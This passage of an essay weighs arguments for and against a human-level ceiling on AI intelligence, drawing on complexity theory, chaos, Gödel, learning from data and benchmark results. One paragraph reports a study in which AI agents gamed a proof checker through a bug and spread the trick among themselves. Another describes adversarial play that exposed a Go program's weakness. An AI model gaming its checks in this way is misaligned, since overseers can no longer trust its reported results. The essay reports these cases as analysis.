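Intelligence can also help by narrowing the search. With 100 true-or-false variables, there are about 10^30 combinations to try. If a guess gets all but five variables right, the correct combination is among the roughly 79 million that differ from the guess in at most five places, and a laptop could check those. *Learning Augmented Exact Exponential Algorithms* (Belova, Dementiev and Sagunov, 2026) presents a general way to use machine-learned predictions to speed up a family of exact algorithms for NP-hard problems. When the predictions are bad, the worst cases remain just as hard. But a mind that recognises patterns better than people do would make better guesses, so it could solve problems that they cannot.

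A conjecture can also be mistaken for a limit. The exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, holds that any method for solving 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) time in the worst case, for n variables and some constant c above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published AI-generated proofs that the hypothesis is false. Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he had not checked the proof but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". According to Eurasia Review, an outside examination involving Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams was still under way in late November.

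The new method would be of little practical use. OpenAI's version runs in 2^(O(n·log log n/√log n)) time for n variables. If the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent doesn't drop below n for good until there are more than 65,536 variables. Fortnow adds that the method gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Even so, if the proof holds, AI has disproved an assumption that researchers had used for decades to derive other limits.

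AI may also be helping to establish limits on computation. In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP question. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that Anthropic's proof had passed three independent automatic checkers, but there was no public record of a full review by mathematicians. The result wouldn't settle P versus NP, though the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far away.

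Quantum computers probably won't remove such limits either. In the same month, the company Physical Superintelligence announced a proof that quantum computers can be exponentially faster than classical ones only on problems with a structure they can exploit, at least when speed is measured by how many times a computer consults its input. The proof had not yet been peer reviewed, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI*.

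### Forecasting chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. A simple example is to take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop the whole part, and repeat. Starting from 0.3 gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Starting from 0.301 gives nearly the same numbers at first, but the eighth is 0.056. The rule is simple and involves no randomness, but any error in the starting number doubles at every step, so someone who knows that number only to the nearest thousandth can't predict the tenth result. More intelligence wouldn't help, because the data doesn't contain the missing digits.

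Suppose a forecaster measures the present state with an error e and can tolerate an error of up to a. If errors double every d days, the forecast is useful for d·log₂(a/e) days. With a doubling time of two days, making the measurements a thousand times more precise adds about 20 days, since a thousand is about ten doublings. Adding another 20 days requires another thousandfold improvement. Weather forecasts may gain even less, because errors in small features such as individual clouds grow faster than errors in large ones. Raye adds that quantum uncertainty sets an absolute limit on the precision of measurements.

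Wolpert's *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I* proves a more general limit, that no physical computer can correctly predict the future of every system outside itself before that future arrives. The proof still allows for a computer that predicts most things well.

Raye argues from limits like these that extra intelligence gains little in many of the domains people care about. The long-run behaviour of weather, ecosystems and economies is unpredictable with any amount of computing power. Most records of the past are gone, and no reasoning can restore them. Some causal questions can't be answered from observational data, however much there is. If people who take a drug live longer, the drug may be helping them, or healthier people may be more likely to take it. A superintelligence with only these data could not tell which was true unless they happened to contain something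 that separates the two explanations.

### Steering instead of forecasting

But a superintelligence could run a trial that assigned the drug at random, or ask people to run one. Raye concedes that better reasoning leads to better experiments, which produce better data to reason about.

Control can replace prediction in a similar way. A stick balanced on a fingertip begins to fall if it tilts at all, and the tilt doubles several times a second. Nobody could place the stick precisely enough for it to stay up by itself for a minute, but many people can keep it up that long by watching it and moving their hand. In the example where errors double every two days, someone who measures and corrects the system every day can keep the error from growing by more than a factor of about 1.4 between corrections, and can do so indefinitely without a long-range forecast. Chaos can make control easier, since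 small pushes have large effects. Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed in 1990 that tiny, well-timed adjustments can hold a chaotic system in a regular cycle.

This reply works only where somebody can intervene. No one can adjust the atmosphere every few hours, and a government that tries to steer an economy has to deal with people who anticipate its moves. Even where an AI can intervene, it may have to wait for the result. Genewein and colleagues note that an AI could propose new physical laws or biological mechanisms at digital speed but would have to wait for chemical reactions to run and organisms to grow before it could confirm them. Better reasoning reduces the number of experiments needed, but it doesn't shorten a ten-year drug trial.

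Chaos, lost records and slow experiments limit what intelligence can achieve, and would hold back even a mind that reasoned perfectly from everything it knew. Bounds on computation limit intelligence itself, because they restrict how well a mind can reason from what it knows. Only this second kind of limit could make it impossible to build a better reasoner than a person. Limits on achievement reduce a better reasoner's advantage, sometimes to nothing. In Legg and Hutter's game with two fair coins, an AI that surpassed people in every science would do no better than a person who always guessed one head. If most cognitive tasks were like that, AI could never outperform the best humans at nearly all of them. But skill matters in proving theorems, designing machines and diagnosing diseases, where the best people still do much better than the average.

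### Fundamental limits and frictions

Genewein and colleagues' list of fundamental limits on superintelligence includes bounds from physics, complexity theory and logic, as well as the pace of real-time events, the time and energy it takes to move matter, and incomplete knowledge. They conclude that superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. But they say the list doesn't help much in predicting particular abilities, such as curing ageing or simulating a whole human brain.

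They nevertheless think it unlikely that AI will level off at or near the human level, at least if groups of AI systems count. Their main reason is that digital systems have advantages that grow with computing power. These systems can read, calculate and remember more as their hardware improves. They can also move to a better computer, make exact copies of themselves and share what they learn with the copies.

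Besides the shortage of training data, Genewein and colleagues list several other possible frictions. The money, chips and energy for larger models might run out, or neural networks might be the wrong method. Research may get harder as fewer easy discoveries remain, and governments may deliberately slow development. Some frictions have obvious remedies. For instance, more efficient algorithms save energy, and revenue from a successful AI product pays for more chips.

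The abstraction barrier is more fundamental. Co-author Alexander Lerchner suggests that AI trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but cannot form new ones from raw experience. The report gives the example of a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. It seems very unlikely that such a model could arrive at general relativity. The example fairly describes current models, but it compares a single model with a whole society working over centuries, and no individual who had read only pre-Newtonian science ever arrived at general relativity either.

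Another obstacle is that AI that is better than its examiners is hard to evaluate. If nobody can tell whether a change has made a system more intelligent, developers cannot select for intelligence, and progress may stall. Systems can also learn to exploit flaws in a test. In one study that Genewein and colleagues describe, AI agents at a simulated conference had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread through the group, though some agents protested and tried to alert the organisers. People can repair a proof checker, but there may be no quick test for the quality of a political strategy or a scientific theory.

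Even if one of these obstacles held each AI at the human level, computing power could still grow, and companies could run more and faster copies. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more and better hardware, grows about tenfold a year. Ten more years at that rate would allow ten billion copies for every one that runs today. They find it hard to see how so many fast human-level systems would fall short of superintelligence.

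Many tasks divide into parts, and a large, fast AI workforce would finish them far sooner than any human organisation. Other tasks depend on the quality of a single judgement. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game against a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves. The team had several strong young players to advise it and a day to think about each move, but Kasparov won.

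## Arguments that the ceiling lies at or near the human level

A ceiling prevents AI from surpassing people only if it lies near or below the human level. Some arguments for such a ceiling apply to every possible mind, so the ceiling would have to lie at or just above the level the best humans have already reached. Other arguments apply only to machines, whose ceiling could be anywhere, even below the level of an average person.

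### Universality

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers", who can come to understand anything that any mind can understand. Roughly, the argument is:

1. Given enough time and memory, a universal computer can carry out any computation that any physical system can.
2. Every mind is a physical system, so whatever an AI does when it understands something is a computation.
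3. People can also carry out any computation, with pen and paper or computers to help them, and they can create new explanations.
4. Therefore no mind can understand anything that people could not also come to understand.

The first premise is the physical Church–Turing thesis. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) explains why many physicists believe it. As far as anyone knows, every physical process obeys quantum mechanics, so a quantum computer could simulate it. An ordinary computer could simulate the quantum computer, though it might take exponentially longer. An intelligent machine might therefore find quicker ways to compute things, but it couldn't compute anything that a clerk with pen, paper and unlimited time couldn't. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) notes that some experts regard the human level as special for this reason rather than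 out of vanity.

But nobody has unlimited time. A computer that matches the brain might do about 10^15 operations a second. A clerk who did one operation a second would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of its work. Home computers of the 1980s were universal in the same sense, given an unlimited supply of disks, and nobody thinks they were as intelligent as today's AI. Two minds that can understand the same things in principle may still differ enormously in what they can do in a week.

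Copying gives machines a further advantage, since each human mathematician takes more than twenty years to educate. According to Genewein and colleagues, identical AI systems can also pool their learning by averaging the changes that each one's experience makes to its network. An AI that was as good as the best mathematician and ran a thousand times faster would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. Deutsch answers that people could use technology to increase their own speed and memory. Perhaps they could, but the AI would still have surpassed people as they are now.

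Some doubt that speed matters so much. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, adapts an example from the writer Vernor Vinge, arguing that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy replies that nobody has tried the experiment, and that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play a decent game. Either way, the example doesn't support Deutsch's position. If people can understand things that no dog could, other minds might understand things that no person could. If minds don't differ in this way, then speed, memory and accuracy matter more, and machines can have more of each.

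Genewein and colleagues report a doubt raised by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence. People can process far more information than they can take in or pass on, so they have to form deep models and abstractions to predict and communicate. Machines can exchange huge amounts of data, so they may never need to form such abstractions. Training on human writing seems to give machines some human abstractions anyway, but it is unclear whether these are enough.

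### Whether people are already close to the maximum

Hutter raises the possibility that people are already nearly as good as possible at achieving their goals. He argues that behaviour that once seemed irrational often makes sense when an observer identifies the right goal. For example, someone who refuses a bet that would make money on average may want to avoid ruin. If most apparent mistakes were like this, machines with enormous computing power, but with senses and means of acting no better than people's, would be more intelligent than people, but not incomprehensibly so. Hutter doubts that people are near-optimal but says he cannot rule it out.

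This reasoning is flawed because any behaviour is perfect for some goal. A chess player who loses every game is playing perfectly if the goal is to lose, so a fair test has to fix the goal in advance. Doctors have always wanted to cure their patients, yet for some two thousand years they practised bloodletting, which usually did harm. Modern doctors have the same kind of brain and the same goal, and they do far better. Much of the improvement comes from accumulated knowledge, but a better reasoner might have thought much earlier of comparing patients who were bled with patients who weren't. Even if people were near-optimal, a machine could still surpass them by being slightly better than the best of them at nearly everything.

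Walsh argues that intelligence may have limits beyond those that the laws of physics place on every thinking machine, because it is complex and complex systems often have limits that nobody could have deduced from those laws. His example is Dunbar's number, the limit of 100 to 250 stable relationships that a person can maintain. Walsh sees no reason to suppose that people are close to the limits of intelligence, but he also sees little reason to think that those limits are far above the human level. Yampolskiy replies that the limits may be too far away to matter in practice.

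Walsh's point is a sound warning against confidence. But if nobody knows where the limits are, they could lie anywhere above the human level, and only a small part of that range is close enough to stop AI from surpassing people. It would be a coincidence if they fell there, though how unlikely a coincidence depends on the scale, and there is no agreed scale. Dunbar's number is also a poor example of a limit that machines would share, since it comes from a correlation between brain size and group size in primates. We would expect a species with a larger brain to have a higher limit. Walsh himself predicted in 2016 that machines would reach superhuman intelligence in 30 or 40 years. He was disputing the claim that their intelligence would then grow exponentially.

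### What mathematicians can see

Gödel's incompleteness theorem is the basis of the best-known argument for a ceiling that applies only to machines. The philosopher J. R. Lucas published it in 1961:

1. A machine that does mathematics follows fixed rules, so some formal system F contains everything it can prove.
2. If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, then it cannot prove a certain sentence G, which amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence".
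3. A person can see that G is true.
4. Therefore people can do something that the machine cannot, whichever machine it is.

The physicist Roger Penrose later developed another version, which *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes in an appendix opposing the argument. Suppose a mathematician's reasoning is exactly F, and the mathematician assumes this. Let F′ be F with that assumption added. Everything the mathematician can now work out should follow from F′. But the mathematician can see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and that sentence does not follow from F′. Penrose concludes that the mathematician's reasoning is not F.

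The standard reply is that people can't see that G is true unless they know that F is consistent. Gödel's theorem shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that much itself. Mathematicians are confident that simple systems such as basic arithmetic are consistent. But here F is supposed to include all of a mathematician's own reasoning, and mathematicians make mistakes. Even Gottlob Frege, a very careful logician, published axioms from which Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction. Penrose responds that mathematicians can correct their errors, so their considered judgements are reliable. In a 1995 review of Penrose's book, Chalmers traced the contradiction in Penrose's argument to the assumption that mathematicians know their own reasoning is sound. That assumption leads to a contradiction whether or not mathematicians are machines.

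People have blind spots of the same kind. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction, but that doesn't make everyone else more intelligent than Lucas. Similarly, a machine that could never establish its own Gödel sentence might still prove more useful theorems than any mathematician.

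The argument also does not rule out every kind of artificial mind. Penrose thinks understanding consciousness may require new physics, possibly connected with the collapse of the wave function, that no computer could simulate. If the brain relies on such physics, engineers might be able to build a device that relies on it too. A quantum computer would not be enough, because an ordinary computer can compute the same things given enough time. The philosophers Grabowska and Gunia (2024) also conclude that quantum technology alone will not produce superintelligence, which they see as a conceptual problem that nobody has solved yet.

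### Wiedermann's hierarchy

The computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann argued against superintelligence using a theory based on the idea that people and AI systems may both be able to do more than a standard computer. He had developed the theory in *On Super-Turing Computing Power and Hierarchies of Artificial General Intelligence Systems* (2010).

In the standard theory, a Turing machine receives all its input at the start and forgets everything once it stops. A mind receives new information all the time, changes as it learns and has no fixed stopping point. Wiedermann therefore models minds as machines that keep interacting with the world and occasionally receive "advice", outside information that depends only on how much input they have read. The advice need not be computable. It might give the longest time that any program of a certain length runs before it stops. A machine with this advice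 could solve the halting problem for programs of that length, because any program still running after that time would never stop.

The argument against superintelligence is then:

1. Minds form an infinite hierarchy, in which each level can solve problems that no lower level can.
2. Human intelligence lies no higher than a level called Σ₂, which includes the halting problem and some harder ones.
3. The difficulty of these problems grows faster than any computer could keep up with, even if computing power grows exponentially.
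4. Therefore AI will not solve problems that are beyond people in principle.

Wiedermann supports the third premise with the "busy beaver" problem, which asks how long a very simple machine can run before it stops. The record-holder with five internal states stops after 47,176,870 steps, while one with six states runs for more than 10^2879 steps. Progress in chip-making cannot keep up with such growth.

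The second premise is an unproven proposal that relies partly on Penrose. Wiedermann accepts that nobody knows a systematic way to obtain advice that no computer could produce. If the physical Church–Turing thesis is true, no such way exists, and people and computers are at the same level.

Wiedermann's conclusion is compatible with AI surpassing human intelligence. He calls an AI superintelligent only if it can solve problems that people could not solve even in principle. He expects future systems to solve the problems people can solve, but substantially faster and more reliably. An AI that did this for nearly all cognitive tasks would outperform the best humans. Like Deutsch, Wiedermann argues for a limit on which problems a mind can solve, and an AI within that limit could still solve them much better than people do.

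### Minds too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that machines will not even reach the human level. Their argument is roughly that:

1. To build an AI with human-level general intelligence, engineers would need a mathematical model of what the mind does, because a computer can only run mathematical models.
2. The mind is a complex system. It changes as it interacts with its surroundings, and its behaviour doesn't follow a stable pattern.
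3. Nobody can model such systems accurately enough to reproduce their behaviour.
4. Therefore nobody can build such an AI.

Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten debated a similar point when discussing the book. One commenter wrote that computers can't simulate even a single neuron, because nobody fully understands how neurons grow and prune their connections, but allowed that an artificial neuron with a different structure might behave the same way. That raises the question of how much of a neuron an engineer needs to copy to get the desired effect.

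Building a mind may require very little understanding of it, because people can build things without a complete model of them. Farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes, and evolution produced the brain without a model of anything. In machine learning, developers choose a network, a goal and a training method, and training then determines billions of numbers that nobody could have worked out by hand. The result is a mathematical model, as the first premise requires, but nobody had to understand the mind to produce it.

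Landgrebe and Smith anticipated this reply. In a 2019 paper, they argued that a machine learns from samples of past behaviour, and that if the system that produced them keeps changing, those samples won't represent its future behaviour. They concluded that machine learning could not be extended to cope with human dialogue in its full generality. Chatbots now hold long conversations on almost any subject. That is much more than the argument would lead anyone to expect, though Landgrebe and Smith could say that it still isn't full generality.

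Reproducing a particular system is also harder than building another one of the same type. A weather model can't predict whether it will rain in London on a given day next year, but it can produce a realistic year of weather, with storms and dry spells in about the right places. Similarly, an AI doesn't need to predict what a particular mathematician will think next to do mathematics. The second and third premises, if true, are good reasons to doubt that anyone could forecast a person's life in detail, but they don't show that building an intelligent machine is impossible.

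### Learning from human data

A more recent argument concerns how developers train language models. A model starts by learning to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a vast collection of human writing. The best prediction is whatever a person would have written next, including any mistakes. So, the argument goes, even a perfect learner would write no better than people do.

But predicting a text can be harder than writing it, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has pointed out. Suppose an author multiplies 641 by 6,700,417 and writes "4,294,967,297 is the product of", followed by the two numbers. The author only had to multiply, but to predict the rest of the sentence, a model has to find the factors, which is much harder. So the ability of the people who wrote a text doesn't limit the ability a model can gain from predicting it.

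A model can also do better than the people it learns from by combining their judgements. Suppose nine doctors choose between two diagnoses, and each is right 70 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time, so a model that learned to give the most common answer would be more accurate than any one of them. It would gain nothing on questions where they all made the same mistake, so this method can't take a model far beyond what people collectively know.

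The shortage of human writing to train on, or "data wall", is a separate problem. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade. Developers could train models on text written by other models, but repeating this carelessly makes the models level off or get worse. Improving the text before the next model learns from it works better.

DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, shows how an AI system can improve without human examples. Its neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. A search program then looks several moves ahead and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. Training adjusts the network to suggest the move the search found, so the next search starts from better suggestions and finds still better moves. AlphaZero needed the rules of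 each game but no human games, so its skill was not limited by the standard of human play.

Language models can learn in a similar way when a computer can check their answers. A model attempts a mathematical problem many times, a program marks the attempts, and training makes the successful methods more likely. If the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, a thousand attempts will give it about ten correct solutions to learn from, even if no person knows how to solve the problem. According to Genewein and colleagues, later stages of training, which often use artificial tasks and trial and error, have begun to use more computing power than the initial training on text. The claim that AI only learns to imitate human writing is therefore becoming less accurate.

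This method requires problems that are hard but not too hard, because a model that fails at all thousand attempts has no success to learn from. It also requires a reliable way to mark the answers. In fields without one, AI might stay close to the level of the people who judge it.

Lerchner proposes a limit on forming new concepts, called the abstraction barrier, that would remain even with unlimited data. He argues that only an agent with experiences can connect physical reality with symbols. If he is right, the rapid gains on recent tests show that AI is mastering questions people already know how to ask and check, and its progress beyond them might be much slower.

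Self-play is only a partial reply to this, because people gave AlphaZero the board, the pieces and the rules, whereas physicists had to discover for themselves that force was worth measuring. A better reply is that AI can learn from cameras, instruments and experiments. A new concept is useful if it leads to better predictions, and a machine can check its predictions whether or not it has experiences. Genewein and colleagues suggest that overcoming the barrier may require this kind of interactive learning. Slow experiments would then delay AI but not stop it. A ceiling that comes from training on human writing limits only that training method, which developers can change.

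### Why human intelligence is unlikely to be a maximum

The human brain evolved under constraints that don't apply to machines. It makes up about 2 percent of an adult's weight but uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so our ancestors had to find more food to support a larger brain. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, which probably limits how large the brain can be at birth. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips switch billions of times. Engineers can give a machine more energy, more space and faster components.

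Natural selection favours whatever leads to more surviving offspring, not intelligence for its own sake, so a cleverer brain spreads only if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Hutter notes that more intelligent people today tend to have fewer children. Evolution also had little time, since *Homo sapiens* is only about 300,000 years old, or roughly 12,000 generations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom adds that a technological civilisation could begin as soon as any species was intelligent enough to start one, so the first species to do so was probably only just intelligent enough.

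Differences among people also suggest room for improvement. All human brains have much the same design and use about the same amount of energy, yet a few people can do mathematics that almost nobody else can follow. Part of the difference comes from a very large number of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. In a simplified model, 1,000 variants matter equally, and everyone has an even chance of inheriting the better version of each. The average person then has 500 of the better versions, and the luckiest of eight billion people has about 600, still far short of 1,000.

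The physicist Stephen Hsu has used reasoning like this to argue that human biology would allow far higher intelligence than anyone has ever had. His argument depends on the effects continuing to add up well outside the normal range, which they sometimes do. Chickens of a 2005 commercial breed weighed more than four times as much at eight weeks old as chickens of a 1957 breed given the same feed. But heavy chickens often have trouble with their legs and hearts, and a brain with all 1,000 of the better versions might also have problems.

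Chalmers doubts that evolution has only just reached the upper limit of intelligence, and his doubt doesn't depend on such details. Hutter agrees that there are no good arguments for placing people near the top of the possible biological scale, let alone a scale that includes machines. Fox calls it parochial to imagine a scale with a mouse at one end and Einstein at the other. Walsh points out that Copernicus and Darwin showed that people are less special than they had thought. He uses this against the idea that AI will take off as soon as it passes the human level, but it is an equally good reason to doubt that AI will stop there.

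Together, these considerations make a strong case against a low ceiling on all minds, but the case assumes that extra resources can produce better thinking, and that people or the machines they build can find designs that use those resources well. An elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human brain, so size alone is not enough. The case is weaker against a ceiling that applies only to machines, because facts about evolution don't show what a particular kind of computer program can learn. Fox considers how such a ceiling might work, with machines still beating people at some tasks, such as chess, and people still beating machines at others, such as perception. This position becomes harder to defend each time machines overtake people at another task.

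If there is a low ceiling for all minds, Deutsch's universality offers one possible explanation of why evolution stopped exactly there. Once a species can understand anything, it has no further kind of understanding to evolve, and its knowledge can grow through culture without genetic change. That would explain why people had reached the limit of what minds can understand, but not why the brain's speed, memory and accuracy should also be the best possible, since those depend on food, anatomy and the chemistry of nerve cells.

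## What measured progress shows about a ceiling

If there were a ceiling at the human level, machines should improve until they come close to the best people and then level off. A machine that keeps improving after it has passed the best people in some field has no such ceiling in that field. A stall is harder to interpret, because it could come from a ceiling or from a lack of money, a deliberate pause in training or a test that can no longer measure improvement.

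### Chess and Go

In February 1996 Garry Kasparov beat IBM's chess computer Deep Blue by 4 to 2. In May 1997 he lost to an improved version by 3½ to 2½. Both matches had six games at the slow pace of a world championship, which suited Kasparov, then the strongest human player. Chess programs kept improving after that, though they should have stayed about as good as Kasparov if the human level were a ceiling. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, and the best programs have ratings above 3,500 on the lists that rank computers. The two scales aren't exactly comparable, but with a rating gap of 600 points, Carlsen would be expected to score about 3 percent of the points in a match.

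Machines passed the human level faster in Go. In October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none, and five months later it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. In 2017 DeepMind trained a new version, AlphaGo Zero, entirely by self-play. It won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee.

Such programs still have weaknesses that people can exploit. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program far better than any professional. Researchers had trained another program to search for KataGo's mistakes, and its games showed that KataGo often fails to respond when an opponent slowly surrounds a large group of its stones. Pelrine learned this tactic and used it without a computer's help. A machine can therefore be much better than the best humans on average and still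 lose to an amateur who knows its weakness.

Chess and Go show that machines can surpass people at some tasks that require thought. They are weaker evidence about other fields, because a game has fixed rules, a clear winner and unlimited opportunities for practice.

### Mathematics, coding and persuasion

The futurist Ramez Naam expects AI to become superhuman wherever machines can generate their own practice problems and check the answers without waiting for people or the physical world. Naam (2026) points out in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that machines can already do this in much of formal mathematics and some of computer science.

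AI has improved at mathematics very quickly. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who recalls that in 2023 a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In September 2026, OpenAI reported an AI-generated proof that settles the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. According to Patel, the AI took 88 hours. OpenAI also credits an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with proving the cycle double cover conjecture, a claim about networks that dates from the 1970s.

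An open problem is a demanding test because it compares AI with everyone who has tried to solve it and failed, and because there is no published solution the model could have memorized. If these proofs are correct, AI has solved mathematical problems that the best mathematicians had not. But successes attract more attention than failures, so it is hard to know how many problems the same systems failed to solve. Patel attributes the results partly to extraordinary persistence. Proving a conjecture also doesn't show that a system could have come up with one worth proving.

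Security research provides a similar comparison for coding. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser. Firefox's code is public, and its makers pay outsiders who report such flaws, so many skilled people had already looked. However, nobody gave a team of human experts the same time and money to search again, which would have been a fairer comparison.

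Persuasion is further from mathematics, since no program can check whether an argument is good. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with debate champions and professional fundraising canvassers. The AI was more persuasive than the champions and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real money. This weakens the claim that AI surpasses people only where a computer can check the answers. But getting a donation is a short task with a single goal, and winning a colleague's trust over several years may be quite different.

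### Unfamiliar puzzles

A critic could reply that AI does well only at kinds of problem that people have already written a lot about. The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to test this. The player gets a small two-dimensional puzzle game with no instructions and must work out what the controls do and how to win. People can solve all the games. The score compares how many actions an AI takes with how many people need, so an AI that wins only after many random moves gets little credit.

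When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50 percent, more than 99 points below people. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7 percent on the games that the foundation keeps from public view, in a run that cost $26,000. By then, more than half of the gap that might have looked like a ceiling in the spring had closed.

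The score depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The 62.7 percent comes from the foundation's standard harness, which lets a model keep notes as it plays. The foundation treats this harness as the fair way to compare models. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 percent with another harness that used memory features designed by OpenAI.

OpenAI had already run into this problem in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol did surprisingly badly. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's earlier reasoning. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. When OpenAI let Sol keep its reasoning and compress it as it grew, the model solved all six levels. Part of the model's apparent inability to learn therefore came from losing its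 earlier reasoning, which two settings fixed. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this explanation, but anyone can run the model both ways and compare the scores.

### What a full score means

AI companies and researchers have repeatedly had to replace their tests because models soon get nearly every question right. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that by 2018 language models had beaten the human score on a test of reading comprehension, although they were still useless for most tasks. The test measured a narrower skill than its name suggested.

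Scores must also flatten as they near 100 percent, however much more the systems could learn. On an exam with 50 questions, a student who knows just enough to answer them all gets the same score as one who could have written the textbook. Errors in the answer key can create a false ceiling below 100 percent. If the key has five wrong answers, a student who answers every question correctly will score 90 percent.

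Scores on tests that rely on human judges can flatten for another reason. On the website Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer, and the site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. For the last full week of November 2026, IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 1503 overall and its much newer Claude Fable 5.2 at 1502. Even the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 1527, would win only about 53 percent of votes against Opus 4.6. On their own, these ratings could suggest that progress had almost stopped.

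But Fable 5.2 came first in Arena's separate ranking for building websites, and it led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from several tests, with a score of 65. The flat ratings could have causes other than a limit on the models. Most questions people ask in a chat may be easy enough that the older model already answers them well, and voters may also be unable to tell a good answer from a better one.

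A test can show that AI has surpassed people only if it has room above the best human score. Chess matches, open problems in mathematics and contests with professional persuaders have that room. ARC-AGI-3 has very little, because its scale ends roughly where a system plays as efficiently as people do.

### Where people are still ahead

AI research is a good place to look for remaining human advantages, because companies have strong reasons to automate it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave research questions from two unpublished papers to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result. Two cases are very few,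 and the reviewers already had their own answers in mind. Still, the agents failed at open-ended research, where the quality of the work is hardest to check automatically.

AI is also less reliable than its best results suggest. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on the time a skilled person would need. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that this model, released in late 2025, had a 50 percent chance of completing a task of 4 hours and 49 minutes, but an 80 percent chance only for tasks of up to 27 minutes.

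That difference matters in a long project. If a system completes each step of a 20-step project with 80 percent reliability and can't correct its mistakes, it will finish the project about once in 87 attempts. With 99 percent reliability, it will succeed about four times in five. A system can therefore seem close to human ability on single tasks but be nearly useless for a whole project, and a modest improvement in reliability can make a great difference. By the spring of 2026, METR's 80 percent limit had risen to about three hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

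The computer scientist Hector Zenil and his colleagues look for a more basic weakness with their SuperARC test, which shows a system a sequence and asks for a rule or short program that generates it. A program that just prints the sequence earns little credit. They found that newer language models brought only small and fragile gains, which they attributed to memorisation. A method that searches systematically through short programs did better on short binary sequences. This is evidence against relying on language models alone, but it doesn't show a ceiling for machines, because the search method also runs on a machine. By itself, that method would become impractical for longer programs, since the number of possible programs doubles with every extra bit.

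These weaknesses show that AI had not surpassed human intelligence by late 2026. They would be evidence of a ceiling only if they persisted while developers kept trying to fix them. So far, reliability on long tasks has improved quickly, and it is too early to tell whether research judgement is improving.

### Diminishing returns

Even where AI keeps improving, each gain may take more effort than the last. As in Chalmers's example of shrinking gains, whether the total then has a limit depends on how fast the gains shrink. Suppose AI gains one unit of ability in the first year. If each later gain is half the one before, the total after each year is 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and it never passes 2. If the later gains are a half, a third, a quarter and so on, the total is 1, 1.5, 1.83 and 2.08, and it grows without limit. This is because a third plus a quarter is more than a half, and so is the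 sum of the next four gains, then the next eight, and so on.

After three years, the two totals differ by less than 5 percent. If the best humans are at 3 on this scale, AI never reaches them in the first series but passes them in the eleventh year of the second. If they are at 10, AI takes 12,367 years to pass them in the second series. Even without a ceiling, diminishing returns can delay AI for so long that the result is practically the same as if there were one.

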